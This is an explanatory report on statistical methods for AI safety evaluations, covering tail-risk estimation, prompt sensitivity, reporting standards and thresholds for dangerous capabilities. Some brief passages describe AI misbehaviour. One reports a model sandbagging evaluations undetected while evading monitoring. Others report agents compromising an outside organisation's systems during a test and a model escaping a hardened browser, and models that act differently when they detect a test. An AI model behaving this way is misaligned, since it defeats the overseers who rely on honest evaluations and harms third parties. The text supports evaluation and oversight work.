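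In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests and drew 10,000 responses to each. With one response per request, generated by always taking the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

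These shares may be inflated, because an automated judge makes rare mistakes. If it wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, then 63% of requests that get only safe responses will be flagged at least once in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues don't measure the judge's error rate at this scale, so the average chance of harm per request is a better statistic than the share of requests with any harm.

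Brute-force sampling is expensive, so they also used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They draw $k$ responses from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of response $x_i$ under the original model and the copy, and $h$ is 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then $\frac{100}{500} \times \frac{1}{2000}$, or one in 10,000. Sampling directly from the original model would take tens of thousands of responses to produce a few harmful ones. The method requires the model's weights, so outside evaluators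 can't apply it to most commercial models.

Another language model rewrote 309 of the study's requests in 25 ordinary ways each, with no attempt to get around refusals. The rewrites often changed the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance was about one in a million under the original wording and 19% under the worst of the 25 rewrites. Estimates near one in a million are uncertain, but most of these differences between wordings would not appear in a test with one response per wording.

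Angell and colleagues then used some of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the others. They applied the formula for the best of several templates, replacing each template's score with a query's chance of harm. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers divided the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Predicting the risk from entirely new requests should be harder.

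In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output, and found that the probabilities varied substantially with the source of the prompts. Because their prompts are strings of words generated from another model's vocabulary, they treat the results as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect with real users' prompts.

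Real conversations are the obvious source for estimating realistic rates of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next response. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. One prediction was far too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it did well on behaviours whose rates changed substantially. It can't measure very rare failures, so evaluators still need prompts chosen to be difficult to study those.

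### Small datasets and unstated settings

In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue that noise and bias enter at every stage of a safety test. Commonly used datasets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40 of them. If 75 of 150 prompts produce a harmful response, the 95% interval for the rate of harmful responses is about 42% to 58%, and this doesn't include variation from rewording the prompts or repeating the test. Most papers don't report an interval.

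Settings that papers often leave out also affect the results. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B under several reasonable setups, which differed in details such as the markup around the user's text and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system message, it was 47%. All of these are valid measurements, but a reader who sees only one can't tell whether another model with a rate of 60% is safer.

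Beyer and colleagues ask for larger datasets, fixed subsets for quick experiments, several judges with some checking by hand, and over-refusal results alongside safety results. They also want evaluators to sample several responses at the temperatures people use, instead of always taking the most probable next word. Larger datasets alone would not solve prompt sensitivity, because they don't shrink the prompt term in Messing's variance formula. Beyer and colleagues note that two popular sets, AdvBench and XSTest, are highly repetitive in structure.

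The paper also presents counterarguments to its position. Small datasets are cheap and let university groups test ideas quickly, and 50 prompts are enough to show a large effect. Machine learning has also progressed for years with flawed metrics. These are good reasons to tolerate noise when testing whether a new attack or defence works at all, but they are much weaker when a developer wants to show that a harmful-response rate is below 0.1%.

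### Safety prompts that become well known

Publishing a safety prompt can change how later models respond to it, because the text may end up in their training data. Beyer and colleagues worry mainly that this could inflate safety scores, a problem that AILuminate's confidential prompt set is meant to prevent.

Testing with a single prompt may also overstate how often a model misbehaves. In 2024, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a scenario in which a model under pressure has the chance to assist with insider trading. Other researchers later wrote 200 versions with the same meaning. Half were close to the original in length, and the rest were much shorter or much longer. They ran every version, including the original, 100 times on each of several models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. A Llama 3 model assisted in more than 85% of runs with the published text and in about 1% with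 shorter versions. Qwen 3 assisted in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with slightly shorter ones.

The researchers suspect that the published text itself had come to trigger the behaviour. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of publication from the effect of length. The failure rate was also high for rewordings about as long as the original, and a much shorter version may lose some of the pressure the scenario is meant to apply. Nobody has shown that the models saw the scenario in training, and its authors had added a marker to help developers exclude it. In either case, a test with only the published prompt would have misrepresented how the Llama model handles the same situation when it is worded differently.

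An evaluator can check whether a model treats a published prompt differently by comparing its results on that prompt with its results on new rewordings of similar length that have never been online. If the rate for the published wording is an outlier in either direction, it shouldn't be the headline rate. Wording can also reveal that a prompt is a test, and Williams and colleagues report that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently.

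### What to report

Reports on refusal and alignment tests should first give the mean harmful-response rate on a fixed set of requests, because multiplying that rate by the number of requests gives the expected number of failures. The set and its original wording should stay the same across models so that changes over time are visible. A matching set of harmless requests shows whether a lower rate comes from better judgment or from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

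Evaluators should report two figures for variation, one for rewordings and one for repeated runs. Testing 400 requests with ten rewordings each and two runs per rewording requires 8,000 responses. Disagreement between two runs of the same wording measures the variation from repetition, and any additional disagreement between different wordings measures prompt sensitivity. For questionnaires about values, the share of wordings that produce each answer is more useful than an average.

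To describe the unsafe tail, the report should give more than a 95% quantile. It should include the harmful-response rate under the worst rewording, measured again on new responses, and the requests with the highest rates. It should also state how many tries each request got, because the share of requests with at least one failure rises with more tries. If no failures occur, the evaluator can still report a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is about $3/n$ for $n$ independent trials. With 8,000 responses that would be 0.04%, but responses to the same request are not independent. If the claim is about new requests of the same kind, it is safer to count only the 400 requests, which gives a limit of 0.75%.

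These figures hold for the system prompt, tools and settings used in the test. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that papers replace the single alignment score with a profile that includes which deployed configurations the evidence covers. Under this proposal, a developer who changes the system prompt after the test would have to rerun at least part of it before quoting the old rate.

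## Using score distributions for dangerous-capability thresholds

A capability threshold concerns whether a motivated person could obtain a dangerous ability from a model with a realistic amount of effort. An average score over ordinary prompts doesn't measure this, because someone planning an attack has no reason to use only ordinary prompts.

### How much effort counts

Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines dangerous-capability thresholds relative to existing tools. A model reaches a threshold if access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm beyond what those tools already allow. If a model is below every threshold, its developer can argue that it is safe to release because it lacks dangerous capabilities, however easily people can get around its refusals. Low scores on capability tests are the main evidence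 for this argument, so a test that fails to bring out a dangerous capability the model has will make the model look safe.

The answer also depends on who the motivated person is. Gekker and colleagues consider a decision maker who worries that software developers will attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These developers can already program and know the network, so help with either adds little. They may lack the skill to move from one machine to another without standard security software noticing. Prompts that test whether a model can help with this should resemble what a competent developer would write, because prompts from complete novices could understate the danger.

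Elicitation should aim for the score that someone could probably reach with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would apply, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends. Anyone who steals a model, or downloads one with public weights, can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, so evaluators should test a version without safeguards that suppress its abilities. New techniques can also raise scores after release. The paper cites Glazunov and Brand, who used tools and step-by-step reasoning to improve results on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2 by up to 20 times. Active elicitation also helps evaluators check that nobody has adjusted the model to fail tests of abilities it still has.

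Evaluators can always find another way to improve a score, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. They could put in more effort than any attacker would, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves the right amount as an open question. Until someone specifies an amount, such as two people working for three weeks, "the score after realistic effort" is undefined, whichever quantile an evaluator chooses.

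Some thresholds require evidence from people, such as a human uplift trial, in which participants attempt a difficult task with a model's help and evaluators compare them with a group that has only ordinary tools. Suppose 3 of 30 people succeed with a search engine and 9 of 30 succeed with the model. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, so a trial of this size can barely detect even an effect this large. Participants write their own prompts, so the result includes prompt variation without anyone designing a pool of prompts. However, that variation reflects the people recruited, who may be less persistent than an attacker.

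### What developers and the law require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators elicit capabilities using the system's most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, and the best available scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in steps. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, evaluators should also try fine-tuning. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

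OpenAI sets score levels, called "indicative thresholds", for its automated tests in advance. If a score crosses one, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs it with other evidence and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. If no score does, the group may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend no further action. The choice of statistic matters most in this second case, because a low score from one badly chosen prompt could end the inquiry. The framework's rules on measurement don't specify which statistic to use across prompts. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so these rules may change.

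Anthropic's 2023 policy required evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold scaling buffer between a tested model and a threshold. In 2024, the company replaced both numbers with general requirements to match the expected efforts of adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic (2026) reported in a public log that some 2024 evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step prompting or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It also reported that available techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer.

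The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 2026, sets no elicitation procedure or numerical margin. In it, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The company asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is contained, and publishes its own analysis in Risk Reports.

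Some of Anthropic's thresholds would be hard to turn into a benchmark score. A model reaches the automated research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also reaches it if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but acknowledged that this decision took more subjective judgement than it would like.

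Google can also draw on expert assessment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the usual margin as a buffer measured in months or in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Developers choose a test result that indicates the model is still that far from the threshold, which should leave time to prepare safeguards. This buffer mainly covers capability growth between rounds of tests. A developer may also need a separate margin for methods that nobody has yet tried on the current model.

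The main legal requirement is to have a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the code's risk-management criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules.

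These laws make a framework's wording important. A regulator can check whether a company reported the 95% quantile and added a 5-point margin much more easily than whether its elicitation was adequate. California's fines may discourage precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

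OpenAI combined scores with expert judgement in its decision on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before it had a final answer, OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work that didn't meet them.

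On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level for Astra. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but the company worried about contamination and built a replacement test from 20 newer vulnerabilities. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. This demonstration is closer to the definition of Critical than any benchmark score. The announcement gives the level of access the test results reflect, but not the prompts.

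OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more detail about prompts for its jailbreak tests, which measure whether the model keeps refusing under attack. One test uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts written by other models and reports 95% intervals. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data, which helps show whether the robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks. In another test, the attacker adapts over several turns, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$ attempts. Evaluators could report capability tests the same way, stating the attacker's budget and the worst result within it.

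### A test with a 50% trigger

In this invented example, a developer must add stronger safeguards if a model reaches 50% on a 200-question test about laboratory problems. Evaluators test the model with the developer's usual prompt and with 100 templates that differ only in format. Another team fine-tunes the model and gives it tools.

| Measurement | Score | Triggers safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 100 formats | 42% | No |
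| Developer's fixed prompt | 44% | No |
| 95% quantile of the formats | 49% | No |
| Best format | 58% | Yes |
| Fine-tuned version with tools | 63% | Yes |

Using the median score instead of the fixed prompt's score would make this safety test slightly more lenient. Higher quantiles are stricter, but the choice among them can be arbitrary. If exactly two formats reach 50%, the 98% quantile falls just short of the trigger and the 99% quantile meets it, so two developers with the same data could make opposite decisions.

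No quantile over formats is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. Leaving measurement error aside,

$$Q(p) \;\le\; \text{best format} \;\le\; \text{best method the attacker can afford}.$$

The first step holds by definition. The second holds because an attacker can use any format in the pool or a method outside it. Even 63% is only the best result so far, and another team with a better scaffold might reach 70%.

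Refusals create a gap that changing the format may not close. Suppose the model refuses 20% of the questions under the fixed prompt, the scorer marks those as wrong, and the model could have answered 60% of them correctly. Without refusals, its score would be

$$44\% + 0.20 \times 60\% = 56\%.$$

The model would then cross the threshold with no change in its capability. If all 100 formats produce similar refusals, even the upper tail of the distribution is too low, so OpenAI's rule about testing a version that almost never refuses matters more than the choice of quantile.

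The results are therefore much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If the median were 55%, an ordinary prompt would be enough to reach the threshold. A median of 42% doesn't show what score a determined person could get from the model by searching for better prompts. The developer needs to retest the best format, which scored 58%, on new questions, because the top score in a large pool is partly luck. The developer can tighten safeguards while the retest runs.

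Whether 63% should count depends on who can reproduce it. If attackers can reach the model only through a service that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the score to use may be the one with tools alone. If the developer releases the weights, or someone could plausibly steal them, the score to use is the fine-tuned one.

### How easily a sample misses the dangerous templates

Two of the 100 formats in the example crossed the line. Now suppose that 2% of a much larger population of templates would do so, and an evaluator tests 20 at random. Each draw has a 98% chance of missing, so the chance of missing every time is

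$$0.98^{20} \approx 67\%.$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the evaluator needs the smallest $n$ for which $0.98^n \le 0.05$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3,$$

which means 149 templates. The number rises quickly as dangerous templates become rarer.

| Share of templates that cross the line | Chance that 20 templates miss them all | Templates needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
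|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

An evaluator who tests 149 random templates and finds none that score above the threshold can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of the template population would, but can't conclude that none would. The share of templates above the threshold is also a poor guide to the share of attackers who would succeed, because attackers don't choose templates at random. One person can search until a template works and then post it for everyone to use.

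The calculation also assumes that the evaluator will recognise a dangerous template in the sample, which isn't certain on a short test. With 50 questions, a template whose true score is 52% will score below 50% about a third of the time. PromptEval can cover many templates with relatively little data, but it needs the most data for extreme quantiles, and it would be most likely to miss templates that score much higher than expected from their text.

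Searching for strong prompts is usually a better use of the budget than drawing more random ones. To find out whether any prompt that can be found within the budget reaches 50%, the evaluator should start from the best prompts found so far and try to improve them, as an attacker would. A random sample is still useful for estimating how easily an ordinary user might find the ability by accident.

### Agent tasks

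In many dangerous-capability tests, a model carries out a long task, such as breaking into a test network, instead of answering questions. Each attempt can take hours and needs a working environment, so the tests tend to have few items. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench had 20, which makes each one worth 5 percentage points. At a true success rate of 50%, a single run through 20 items has a standard error of about 11 points.

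Small task sets are a serious problem near a threshold. With a hypothetical 50% trigger and 20 independent tasks, a model with a true success rate of 42% would reach the trigger by chance about 31% of the time, and one with a true rate of 63% would fall short about 8% of the time. Twenty tasks would also be too few to detect differences of a few points between prompt formats, so a spread across formats would be mostly noise.

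More runs would help, but they are expensive. Testing 149 templates on 20 tasks takes 2,980 attempts, which at a hypothetical $100 each would cost nearly $300,000 for one model and one scaffold. Extra runs also require containment. OpenAI reports that agents running an earlier cyber evaluation compromised another organisation's systems, and that Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities while taking the 20-item test.

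An evaluator who has the budget for 400 attempts on 20 tasks should probably compare 20 quite different setups before trying 20 layouts of the same prompt. The setups could vary the tools, the time limit, the number of retries and how several copies of the model divide the work. Glazunov and Brand's gain of up to 20 times came from adding tools and reasoning, while format changes on a large benchmark often move a current model's score by a few points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tests and models.

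Partial credit gets more information from each attempt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends measuring gradual improvement, for example through milestones within a task. A model that finds a flaw, writes an exploit and fails only at the last step is much closer to a dangerous capability than one that never finds the flaw, although both score zero under pass-or-fail marking. But milestones within a task are not independent, so five milestones on each of 20 tasks are not equivalent to 100 separate items.

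An average success rate is the wrong measure for some thresholds. An attacker who needs to break into one hospital can fail 19 times and succeed on the 20th attempt. If the threshold concerns whether a model can do something at all, one verified success under realistic conditions may be enough to cross it, and the remaining runs show how reliable and how expensive the ability is. Failed runs are weaker evidence than successes because the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold.

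### A version that could carry over

A distribution of scores could still help with threshold decisions if each score came from a serious attempt to bring out the ability. Each attempt should be made by a team that chooses its own prompts, tools and training within a set budget, since reformatting a prompt wouldn't be enough. The budget should be based on the threat being considered. Anthropic's old rule of 1% of compute was easy to audit but wasn't directly tied to what an attacker could spend. Its later requirement to match adversaries was tied to that, but was harder to check. Publishing a threat-based budget in people, weeks and computing costs would combine the advantages of both.

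The attempts also have to be independent. Twenty teams that share one scaffold are like a pool of near-identical prompts built from one template, and they will probably all miss the same things. It would help to include outside teams and some teams that don't know which methods the developer has already tried.

With a pool like this, evaluators can put a confidence bound on the upper tail without assuming a bell curve. If $n$ attempts are a random sample of the attempts that comparable attackers would make, the chance that all of them fall below the $p$ quantile is at most $p^n$. The best of the $n$ scores is therefore an upper limit for that quantile with confidence of at least

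$$1 - p^n.$$

An evaluator needs 5 attempts to bound the median with 95% confidence, 14 for the 80% quantile, 29 for the 90% quantile and 59 for the 95% quantile. Twenty attempts bound roughly the 86% quantile, so about one comparable attacker in seven might still do better than the best attempt in the pool.

The weak point is the assumption that attackers are sampled at random, which nobody can do. A professional team may be better than most attackers, in which case the bound is too cautious, or it may lack a skill that a few of them have. A model could also deliberately underperform in every attempt, which would lower the whole distribution, and the confidence bound would not reveal it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports that, when OpenAI's testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without detection. OpenAI suggests elicitation that overcomes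 this behaviour or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it.

The threshold has to use the same statistic as the new scores. Suppose the 50% trigger came from an older model that scored 50% under the fixed prompt and gave novices substantial help in a human trial. Evaluators should put the older model through the same elicitation as the new one. If its best score rises to 70%, the trigger for best scores should also be 70%, and comparing the new model's best score of 63% with the old 50% would exaggerate the danger. One reference model is weak evidence, so a developer would want trial results for several, including some clearly below the danger level. The 50% trigger can stay if it refers to the ability itself, for example because experts judge that anyone who can solve half of these problems by any means could finish the project.

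Finally, there has to be a margin for methods that nobody has tried. A developer could estimate one by going back to older models with newer techniques and recording how far their best scores rise. If $U$ is the upper limit from the attempts, $m$ the margin and $T$ the recalibrated threshold, the developer adds safeguards when

$$U + m \ge T.$$

In the invented case, suppose the 63% was the best of 20 attempts and $T$ is 70%. With 200 questions on the test, the one-sided 95% upper limit on that score is about 6 points higher, so $U$ is about 69%, just below the threshold. The two 95% limits, one for the choice of attempts and one for the choice of questions, both hold with at least 90% confidence. If newer techniques have typically added 4 points to older models' scores, $U + m$ is 73% and the developer has to act.

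The outcome here depends on the margin $m$, the quantity with the least evidence behind it. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to set a precise one. A margin based on past gains is open to a similar objection, since one new technique could add more than all the earlier ones together. But a developer who leaves the margin out in effect sets it to zero, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate.

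Anthropic's experience is also an argument against fixing any such rule in advance. The company stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too conservative, and because its most accurate tests changed often. Gekker and colleagues, however, want thresholds agreed at the design stage. A developer can meet both concerns by committing in advance to the budget, the statistic, the confidence level and the method for setting the margin, while letting evaluators change the tasks and techniques. Each new test would then need its own calibration before its scores could count.

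### Missed dangers and false alarms

A stricter rule catches more of the dangerous models but also restricts more of the harmless ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator could look back at 100 models near a threshold and knew that 10 were dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught, of 10 | Harmless models flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Median format reaches the threshold | 3 | 1 |
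| Upper limit plus margin reaches the threshold | 9 | 30 |

Suppose a missed danger is $C$ times as bad as a false alarm. The first rule misses seven dangerous models and raises one false alarm, for a total loss of $7C + 1$. The second misses one and raises 30 false alarms, for a loss of $C + 30$. The two are equal when $C$ is about 4.8, so the second, stricter rule is better whenever a miss is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, $C$ is probably far higher, even after allowing for the chance that nobody would misuse the model. For an ability that mostly enables petty fraud, $C$ might be lower than five, and the lenient rule could be better.

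False alarms cause real problems. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI concluded that Astra's danger was real, but a harmless model wrongly placed at the same level would bring similar friction and overhead for no benefit. Gekker and colleagues add that overly strict tests can erode people's trust, leading them to discount a warning when a real risk appears.

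Anthropic is also concerned that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This argument has much less force against measures such as tighter security or closer monitoring, which a developer can adopt without falling far behind.

The response can therefore come in stages, as OpenAI's did with Astra. In its August 7 announcement, "cannot rule out" was enough for stricter internal controls, more than three weeks before the company decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. In the invented case, a combined figure of 73% against a threshold of 70% could immediately trigger tighter security and a human uplift trial. The developer would hold back the release, or limit it to vetted users, until the trial showed whether people with the model's help could do the real task that the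 test stands in for.
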